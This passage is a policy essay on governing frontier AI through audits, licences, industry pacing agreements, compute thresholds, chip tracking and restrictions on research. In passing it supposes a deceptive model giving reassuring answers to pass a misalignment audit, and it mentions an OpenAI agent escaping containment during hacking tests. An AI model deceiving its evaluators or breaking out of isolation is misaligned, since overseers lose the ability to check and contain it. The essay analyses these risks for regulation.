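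Ball and Ramakrishnan object to laws whose coverage depends on a model's dangerous properties, because a developer could avoid regulation by not testing for them. Their proposed trigger is spending, so a developer can't avoid coverage this way. But once covered, a developer still has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one creates extra work.

### Who checks that companies keep their promises

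Ball took no side in the dispute because he was advising an organisation that was writing about SB 53, but he thought the argument showed the lack of auditors. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he imagines that Walmart had to publish its accounts in a world without auditors. Publishing them would do little for investors, because nobody could check the figures. California had put AI developers in roughly that position, leaving people to argue online over an ambiguous promise.

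Ball proposes that a private body, with some government oversight, check whether developers do what they say they do. He prefers this to detailed official standards because he doubts that officials could write good ones while the technology changes so fast. A law could set up such a body, or an insurer could demand an inspection before covering a developer. Ball discloses that he has an interest in this proposal, since he advises an institute for verifying AI and holds a small stake in an AI insurance start-up.

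An earlier version of Ball's plan, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), proposed that private bodies certify developers who opt in, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This protection might attract companies that dislike regulation. But it would also weaken the liability that advocates of regulating AI's uses rely on, so certification would have to do more good than the lawsuits it replaced.

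Illinois was the first state to require audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and provide the material the audit needs, including unredacted versions of documents they published in redacted form, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The auditor checks the company against its own framework, so a company with a poor framework could pass every year, and the audit could turn into box-checking.

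Suppose a company's framework says it will check for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) by asking the model about its aims. The model gives reassuring answers, and the company reports that the risk is low. An auditor who checked only whether the company had followed its framework would have to pass the company, even though a deceptive model could have given the same answers.

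METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence for outside review, since a reader of the published report could not have learned it. It is weaker evidence for the Illinois kind of audit, because METR's main complaint was that the methods were not good enough, and an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own methods might never raise that complaint. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, the finding will stop being reassuring as the models improve.

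*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The New York State Senate's pending *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) would address the lack of an adequacy requirement by directing the state's financial regulator to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 and to review them every year.

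Whoever sets or checks the standards may end up serving the industry, a problem known as capture. Ball lists it among the risks of his own proposal. Lawfare discusses one response, a self-regulatory organisation in which developers write rules that bind all of them by law. A government agency would supervise it, and members could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. Finance already uses such bodies. But capture looks like a bigger danger in AI, where the organisation might have ten members who employ many of the people qualified to inspect them. Outside reviewers help only if companies cannot choose lenient ones.

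### Licences

Licensing is the stricter form of company regulation. SB 53 allows a developer to proceed if it publishes the required documents, while a licensing law would make it wait for a regulator's approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the nuclear industry's version without endorsing it: an operating licence for each site, continuous inspection, security checks on staff and compulsory training.

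A regulator could require approval before release or before training. Before release, it can look at test results, but the company may already have been using the model internally for weeks. Before training, there is no model to test, and the sceptical argument seems to apply fully, because a regulator who cannot know what a run will produce has no sensible basis for approving it.

A regulator can still judge the company. Before the run begins, an inspector can check whether the building is secure, whether anyone monitors the company's AI agents, and who has the authority to shut them down. In the case of OpenAI's escaped agent, a licence could have required the company to run hacking tests only on networks with no route to the internet, and to have an outsider try to break the isolation first. Nobody would have needed to predict what the agent would do. This seems to be the best answer to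 sceptics of company regulation, though it works only for dangers that can be contained.

Regulating these companies has considerable drawbacks. A regulator may be slow, or may refuse permission because it fears blame more than it values progress. Established companies can afford the paperwork and may welcome a rule that delays their rivals. A high spending threshold would exempt small start-ups, but a company would still face the rules just as it grew large enough to compete.

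The United States may already have something like licensing without a law. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier model releases based on criteria it has not specified. If so, developers already bear the main burden of a licence, waiting for permission, without knowing how to get it. A statute with published criteria would at least let them plan.

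### Preparing to slow down

Licensing each company does not control the pace of the whole industry. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. A week later the statement had more than 1,300 signatories, according to Gottheimer (2026), a congressman who supports it, in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*.

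The letter did not ask anybody to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) summarises its reasoning: the companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and the systems' abilities could then grow faster than anyone's understanding of them. The signatories disagree about much else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and OpenAI supported it in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

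The signatories want the government involved because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. In an invented version with two companies, the numbers show how well one company does:

| | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
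| It slows | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the other company does, racing is worth one point more. Both therefore race and get 1 each, though both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by slowing down together. Now suppose they sign an agreement under which a company that races loses F points if inspectors catch it, and that inspectors catch it with probability p. Slowing down becomes the better choice when

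p × F > 1.

If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 2 points, and if they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 10. Better inspection therefore makes an agreement possible with milder penalties, which is a good reason to develop inspection tools before anyone needs them. The example assumes that both companies would rather slow down together than race, which may not be true of a company that expects to win or thinks the danger is exaggerated.

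The OpenAI incident seems to have changed some minds about the danger. Axios reports that Sam Altman told a podcast afterwards, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", and said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. A company can evidently stop when its leaders are frightened enough, but an agreement would have to work before they reach that point.

State legislators went further than the employees. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately, with outsiders to verify it. The five signatories, including Wiener, had sponsored the laws in California, New York and Illinois. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe and that AI was likely to advance faster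 than governments could act, in effect conceding that their own laws would not be enough.

Three months later, California legislators tried to write pacing into law with two bills from 7 December, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *RTFB*. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power developers may spend on AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make developers wait before using a new model for research. It could also lead to limits on how fast abilities may advance. The budget limits and waiting times would apply to any line of research, so an inspector would not have to decide which equations were dangerous.

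Congress may stop states from regulating the companies that build the largest models. A bipartisan draft federal bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), though nobody had formally introduced it by early December.

### Developers the law would miss

A company might try to escape a spending trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about this. Courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking and labour law, and with so few frontier developers, an attempt would be easy to spot. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue to prevent the same kind of evasion.

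Foreign developers are harder to regulate. The RAISE Act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, so a Chinese company that meets the size tests and sells to New Yorkers has the same duties as OpenAI, but a fine would be harder to collect. SB 53 sets no territorial limit, but Cooley notes that Californian courts generally presume that state laws apply only within the state. A state could keep an uncooperative company out of its market, but it could not stop the company from training models abroad or putting the weights online. A federal law would have much the same problem, which is why the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asks for an international effort.

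Small developers pose a harder problem. Supervising a few large firms makes sense while only they can build dangerous systems, and Caputo (2025) warned that this might not last. When progress came mainly from ever larger initial training runs, regulators could watch the companies that bought the chips and roughly predict what each run would produce. Caputo saw growing evidence that this period was ending. Ball and Ramakrishnan would reply that a trigger based on total spending still works when companies shift money from one kind of training to another. But that trigger would miss small developers if they could build dangerous systems cheaply.

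They concede that if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough, and that they have no very good answer for what to do about everyone else. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without cooperation between countries. They recommend with most confidence heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure, which would help no matter who built the model.

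## The case for regulating computing power

A developer too small for a spending trigger still needs chips to train a large model. Supporters of regulating computing power use this dependence to answer the sceptical argument. Although research may contain no observable event for a law to use, training has one when the amount of arithmetic the chips have done passes a threshold set by legislators. An inspector can check the total without understanding the ideas in the code.

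### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Very few companies can make AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Two or three firms dominate the special memory these chips need. China is building its own supply chain, but monitoring the existing one still looks feasible.

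Computing power is also one of the few things a developer knows about a large model before training it, because the company has to plan the run and reserve the chips. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities directly, but they use computing power as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict abilities in advance.

A rule tied to computing power would also leave most developers unaffected. Only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

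### Counting the arithmetic

The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. For many language models, a developer can estimate the training total, C, from two figures:

C ≈ 6 × P × D.

P is the number of weights, also called parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per weight for each token. The computer uses two operations to multiply the weight by a number and add the result to a running total, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight.

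For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text,

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

An inspector who doesn't trust the developer's figures can make a second estimate from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second in a common number format. Running at half that speed, 10,000 H100s would train the example model in about 15 days. If the developer's electricity bills were consistent with 60 days of training, the inspector would have reason to question the developer's figures.

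The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods and call for an estimate accurate to within 30 percent. That is precise enough when the thresholds are a factor of ten apart, though a developer close to a threshold could still be unsure whether it has crossed it.

### What happens at each line

The EU AI Act's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used 10^26, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 also uses 10^26. The MIRI draft has much lower limits, and no country has adopted it. The last column of the table compares the example model, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, with each threshold.

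| Line (FLOP) | Law or proposal | Status | What crossing it triggers | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft | Proposal | Advance report, inspectors' approval, monitoring | 630 times the line |
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | In use, not binding | If the model generates language, images or video: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | 63 times the line |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft | Proposal | Prohibition | 6.3 times the line |
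| 10^25 | EU AI Act | In force | Notice to the Commission, risk assessment, testing, incident reports, security | 63% of the line |
| 10^26 | California, SB 53 | In force | Incident reports and basic facts about each model; safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | 6% of the line |
| 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | 6% of the line |

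The MIRI draft would ban the example model, while SB 53 would not apply to its developer. Only the two MIRI thresholds are stopping points. A developer that crosses any of the others may continue training if it meets the extra requirements.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is among the most advanced and therefore poses "systemic risk". The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this line, which may be before training begins. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than presumed, but the Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk, according to its *General FAQ*. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict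 access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The EU leaves some research out of the computing power it counts toward its threshold. Developers must count fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and the computing power they use to generate private training data, including data they throw away. They need not count exploratory experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them, such as a more efficient way to train. A laboratory could therefore use any amount of computing power to test new ideas without moving closer to the threshold. This protects research, but it also means the EU would learn of a breakthrough only once somebody used it in a large model.

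Computing power is easy to measure, but nobody knows where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Only four specify thresholds, and those for outright bans range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They chose 10^24 because they don't expect models trained with less to be dangerous with current methods, and would rather set the limit too low than too high.

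The EU and MIRI might want to move their thresholds in opposite directions. The EU's threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, so the Commission has a reason to raise it as the frontier moves. MIRI's would have to come down, because it is meant to mark a fixed level of danger and better methods each year reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability. Under the MIRI draft, the head of a new technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

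### Why MIRI chose 16 chips

A limit on training does little if developers can train at sites nobody inspects. The MIRI draft would therefore require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept at a declared, monitored site. The rule covers chips in one place and chips networked to work together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any hobbyists.

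The number comes from how long such a small group would take to reach the two lines. In a less precise number format that developers can use for training, an H100 has a top speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half speed would do about 1.6 × 10^16, so reaching the monitoring line would take

10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 625,000 seconds,

or about a week. Reaching 10^24 would take 100 times as long, about two years, and the example model would take more than 12 years. People with 16 unmonitored chips could break the rule about monitoring quite easily. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far seemed harmless.

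A larger hidden cluster is more worrying. On the same assumptions, 1,000 chips would reach the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could reliably find a cluster of that size. This looks like the weakest point of the plan. The low limit provides some protection, because the same chips would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A secret project that broke the limit could therefore still be far behind the largest models, unless its researchers had found much better methods.

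### Finding the chips and checking their use

Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to find its larger groups of chips and register their location, type and serial numbers. Officials could check sales records and power use, interview the technicians who build data centres, and require owners to report what they have. Data centres with 100,000 chips are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. Large sites could stay where they are and in private hands, but the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger data centre and use them remotely.

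Scher and colleagues would track old chips as well as new ones, even though tracking only new chips would be much easier and new chips will soon outnumber old ones. They argue that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, however small their share of the world's total. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and countries would have to halt production at any factory where this was impossible.

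Inspectors who know where a chip is would still have to determine whether it is being used for training or for inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or do work. Measurements of power, heat and network traffic would give them some clues. They could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange data, while separate groups can serve separate users, so slow connections would hamper training more than inference.

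Operators would also have to declare what their chips had been doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to check the results. Devices built into the chips might eventually allow remote checks, but Scher and colleagues think secure versions are two to five years away. Until then, they want inspectors on site, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

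Inspectors already do something similar for nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors, and has placed over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. This is good evidence that countries will tolerate continuous monitoring by outsiders, but weaker evidence that the monitoring would work for AI. Uranium is physically different from other metals, whereas forbidden and permitted computations can run on identical chips.

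The monitoring would also expose secrets. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site before approving a training run above 10^22 FLOP, and the new technical body's staff could examine all the code and data. The draft provides for supervised access and bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices, but Scher and colleagues admit that sensitive information could leak. Companies would have reason to worry, because inspectors can remember a clever method without copying a file.

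### What export controls add

A national threshold does little to constrain developers in other countries. Export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad, can limit how many chips those developers get. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips and of the machines that make them. A government can impose these controls without access to foreign data centres or an agreement with the receiving country.

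Large-scale smuggling undermines American export controls on chips, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The proposed Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a mechanism that helps officials detect diversion. One option is for a chip to answer a signal from a server at a known location. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip was no more than 1,500 kilometres away. This could show that a chip had not moved to another continent, but not what it was computing.

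The industry disagrees about whether such tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster has an interest in the bill's success. But the association also has an interest in avoiding new obligations, and Nvidia's engineers should know what its chips can do.

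The bill would not necessarily require location signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because smugglers who know the date can move the evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticism is sensible. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that by 8 December the House's annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

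Export controls don't limit what domestic developers can train, and they give other countries a reason to build their own chip industries. The MIRI draft would use them to give countries a reason to join its agreement. Members could normally buy chips from one another but would normally have to refuse to sell them to nonmembers. The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a country that acquired a whole factory and then left the agreement could produce new chips for much longer.

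### Does a FLOP count measure danger?

Critics accept that a government can count FLOP but object that the count is a poor guide to risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects fixed thresholds to fail.

A computing threshold can cover models that aren't very capable and miss ones that are. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP would count the same as a capable chatbot trained with that amount, but it would only play chess. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the amount that triggers the EU's presumption. Data quality and training methods can matter as much as the amount of computing power, and a FLOP count measures neither.

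The Commission concedes that training compute is "an imperfect proxy" but defends it as the most suitable measure for now. It corrects some of the proxy's mistakes by other means. Its guidelines do not count the chess program as a general-purpose model, and the Commission could designate a dangerous model even if that model had used little computing power. The MIRI draft similarly allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

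How accurate a threshold needs to be depends on what it triggers. If the EU's threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to send a notice and argue that the model is harmless, which is a modest burden for a rule that everyone can apply in advance. If a ban covers a harmless model, nobody can use it. Hooker's objection is therefore much stronger against MIRI's prohibition than against the EU's duty to notify. People will still accept many mistaken bans if they think the next large model could kill everyone, but not if they think the danger is remote.

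### Gains from further training and longer use

Developers can also improve a model after its initial training, often with little additional computing power. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing power used in the initial run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For the example model, that would be less than 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Existing and proposed rules cover this only in part. A developer that fine-tunes its own model has to add the extra FLOP to the total it counts under EU rules. But another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute (2.1 × 10^24 FLOP in this case), far more than ordinary fine-tuning would use. The MIRI draft caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. That would allow the 1 percent improvement, though inspectors would have to approve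 it if it took more than 10^22 FLOP.

The count also leaves out gains from using more computation to run the model. Many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer, and a user can have one make many attempts and keep the best. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so the example model uses about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to produce 1,000 tokens. If it first reasons for 100,000 tokens, it uses about 100 times as much and may solve a problem it would otherwise fail, but its training total is still 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

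*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute threshold attaches any duty to inference. One remedy, from *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), is to combine the two amounts in a single score:

score = a × log(training FLOP) + b × log(inference FLOP),

where a and b express how much each kind of computing adds to ability. Suppose, as an invented example, that inference counts half as much as training. Then using 100 times more computing power for each answer would raise the score as much as training with 10 times more. The example model would be equivalent to one trained with 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's line.

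When training ends, nobody knows how much computing power the model will use for inference. A company that runs its own model could promise not to exceed some maximum, but nobody could make that promise for a model whose weights are public. The score would therefore lose one of the main advantages of a training threshold, which is that developers can work out in advance whether they will exceed it.

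Supporters of hardware limits can reply that inference needs chips too. This is a good defence of tracking chips, but it doesn't defend a threshold that counts only training. Inspectors at a monitored data centre could notice that a customer was using an enormous amount of computing power, but they would have to find out what the customer was doing to judge whether it was dangerous. Scher and colleagues say that controls on inference would be more invasive than controls on training, which is one reason they want to stop before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run.

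That plan works better for future models than for existing ones. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many were public. The MIRI draft would let people keep using these models. If somebody discovered a way to get much more out of an old model by running it for longer, limits on training would not help. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement depends on progress continuing to require large amounts of computing power, and they would also restrict some AI research, partly to keep it that way.

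## The case for restricting the research itself

Limits on training get weaker each year if researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict AI research as well, a step they describe as controversial and normally a bad idea. They argue that AI improves through both more computing power and better methods, so a law that stopped only one would still let AI improve through the other.

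### Why limits on chips may not last

If better methods keep cutting the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, work that takes 10,000 chips today will take a single chip within nine years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. That might be impossible, and Scher and colleagues consider it morally undesirable.

A single invention can reduce the need for computing power as much as years of gradual progress. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, by one estimate. Another jump of that size could make inspections ineffective with almost no warning. Such a jump is probably possible, since people learn from far less data than today's models do. An approach unlike deep learning might also need so little computing power that limits on chips would hardly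 affect it.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "better algorithms are just as deadly as better hardware". They don't know whether AI systems that can build smarter successors are one breakthrough away or five, so they would rather nobody looked for the next breakthrough.

A ban could be worth having even if it didn't stop every advance. If it cut progress to a tenth of its present speed, work that takes 10,000 chips today would still take about 3,300 in ten years, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding it. The tenth is an invented figure, and the real slowdown would depend largely on how many people obeyed the ban.

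### How many people would carry on

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop private thought, but they expect a ban to deter all but perhaps 0.1 percent of people. What those few could do depends on how many people have the skills.

Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 named contributors to six recent models. Several leading companies publish no such lists, so the researchers estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff in total. Probably only a few hundred of them are critical. The head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model.

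| Group | Estimated size | 0.1 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 5 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | 70 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Perhaps 10 million | 10,000 |

Police and intelligence agencies could plausibly keep track of the people in the first two rows. They could not watch everyone in the third, though few of those people could make a major discovery.

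A ban would presumably do least to deter people who think AI should replace humanity, so they would be overrepresented among those who ignored it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that some people in the industry already proudly declare this view. Even five determined experts could matter a good deal, since the paper that introduced the transformer had only eight authors. But most of those eight worked at Google and could test their ideas on its chips, and an underground group would find such testing much harder.

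### What Article VIII would forbid

Article VIII of the MIRI draft covers research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four categories.

| Restricted research | Why Scher and colleagues would restrict it |
|---|---|
| Training methods that significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computing power required | People could build dangerous systems without exceeding the limits on training |
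| Methods for training across scattered sites or for evading the limits | People could train outside monitored data centres |
| Better ways to make AI chips | New factories could produce chips that nobody tracks |
| Faster or more efficient chip designs | A hidden data centre would use less electricity for the same work |

The agreement's new technical body would have a Research Controls division with a representative from every member country. The division would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it.

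The draft would require governments to stop anyone from conducting, funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research, or supplying chips for it. The list is long because a company in one country might hire somebody in a second to operate chips in a third, and the draft makes each government responsible for its part. Taken literally, the ban on teaching would stop a lecturer from explaining a prohibited method to students. American courts might not accept this. Mark and Scher (2025), one of whom co-wrote the draft, call the classification of AI research a classic prior restraint.

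The draft permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as the research doesn't advance general abilities. Russell's objection applies to this condition, because a team working on medical diagnosis can't promise that its next technique will be useful only for medicine.

Words such as "significantly" and "dramatically" make Article VIII a standard in Kaplow's sense, so researchers could not tell from the text alone whether a planned experiment was legal. But they could ask the division, which would interpret the categories and could redraw them as the field changed. Over time its answers would amount to a set of rules. This is a reasonable way to manage without a precise line in the treaty. However, the officials could predict the effects of an untested idea no better than anyone else, so they would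 have to forbid a lot of harmless work or let some dangerous work through.

*Article VIII*, a version on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is easier to apply but much broader. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make them more capable or more efficient, and adds a fifth category for approaches to AI other than machine learning. A researcher who found a slightly better way to shrink the step size during training would probably be safe under the version in the paper by Scher and colleagues, but not under *Article VIII*.

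### Checking what researchers do

Article IX would have each country set up an agency that knows the researchers working near the restricted areas, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. Scher and colleagues think the penalties might have to be severe, and suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They would also use incentives, because the agreement would put some experts out of work and those experts might be tempted to accept illegal work.

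American and Chinese officials would interview people who had done restricted research or worked in neighbouring fields, possibly with somebody from the researcher's own government present. They would track where these people worked. They would also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories and projects that closely resemble prohibited research.

The agency would also run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. Without it, the medical researcher who stumbles on a general method would have to choose between hiding the discovery and risking punishment. The system would work only if researchers trusted that a report would not get them into trouble.

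A second problem is that the technical body would have to pass everything it received to the United States and China, so an accidental breakthrough would reach the two governments best able to exploit it. Neither would gain an advantage over the other, and the limits on chips would still apply, but a country planning to leave the agreement could collect valuable ideas first.

Inspectors could check for forbidden research without relying on anyone's honesty by allowing medium-sized training runs to use only approved methods, for example from a published list. An unfamiliar algorithm in such a run would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. This check is probably the best answer to the problem of ideas that leave no trace, because most ideas about AI have to be tested on a computer before they are useful. It would not catch a test small enough to run on unmonitored chips.

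The draft also relies on whistleblowers. It would offer them and their families asylum, forbid retaliation and cancel any contract that required silence. These protections should work better against large projects than small ones. If each person in a secret project has a chance q of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that nobody in a team of n people talks is

(1 − q)^n.

If q is 5 percent, a team of 100 would stay secret less than 1 percent of the time, but a team of five would stay secret 77 percent of the time. Scher and colleagues also expect intelligence agencies to notice large efforts, but they admit that work on an alternative to deep learning might involve only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

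Members could also demand inspections of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours. That is too little time to move a large data centre easily, but enough to erase research notes from a whiteboard. The inspections would need unanimous approval from a council whose first members would be the United States and China, so it seems either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

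### Banning only research done by AI

Some politicians want to restrict only automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work. They particularly fear recursive self-improvement (RSI), a cycle in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Congressman Greg Casar posted "Ban RSI" in November 2026, and said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this alone might win some Republican support, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. The day before the post, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

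Casar has not yet said where research would have to stop. When asked how a ban would work, he referred to the broader bill he had introduced with Sanders, which mentions RSI once and never defines it. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that another congressman, Ro Khanna, planned a bill with criminal penalties that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a state package that includes a temporary moratorium.

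Any such ban has to specify how much help from AI is too much. A programmer who asks a chatbot to fix a line of training code is already using AI to improve AI. A company that gives its agents a goal and a budget and lets them work on their own is much closer to RSI, and many cases fall between the two.

California's SB 27 mostly avoids measuring how much AI helps with research. As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), from April 2027 the bill's limit on the largest developers' research computing would apply whether people or AI agents did the work, and its waiting period for new models would start from the last change to a model's weights. The waiting period gives the law a clear stopping point, because a company knows when it last changed the weights. The bill leaves the length of the wait and the share of computing allowed for research blank for now.

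Suppose AI systems do all the research and each model takes two months to build its successor. Without a required wait, a company could build six generations in a year. If it had to wait four months before putting each new model to work on the next, it could build only two.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they find several ways around it. The wait and the limit on research computing cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the example model from the discussion of computing power, at 6.3 × 10^24, would be exempt. They suspect that a new model of that size could already outperform the older, larger models that companies could use after a wait of several months. A company might also let start-ups do the research with its newest models and then get the results from them. Removing the exemption for smaller models would fix the first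 problem but not the second.

The bill might also come too late. One member of the group sees about an even chance that AI will surpass human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the limits would take effect, and the others expect this later that year. They hope, "quite optimistically", that the bill would gain about a year.

### Whether AI researchers are easier to watch

Inspectors could probably monitor automated research more easily than human research. An AI agent runs on chips and electricity that somebody has to pay for. It also usually leaves a written record of its work, while a scientist being interviewed can choose what to disclose.

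AI agents can do an enormous amount of research in a few days. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or a century. A human institute that did as much would be hard to hide.

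The agents might not have needed many chips, however. Suppose each ran on a copy of the 70-billion-weight example model and produced 50 tokens a second. Running that model takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token, so the whole group would need

10,000 × 50 × (1.4 × 10^11) = 7 × 10^16 operations a second.

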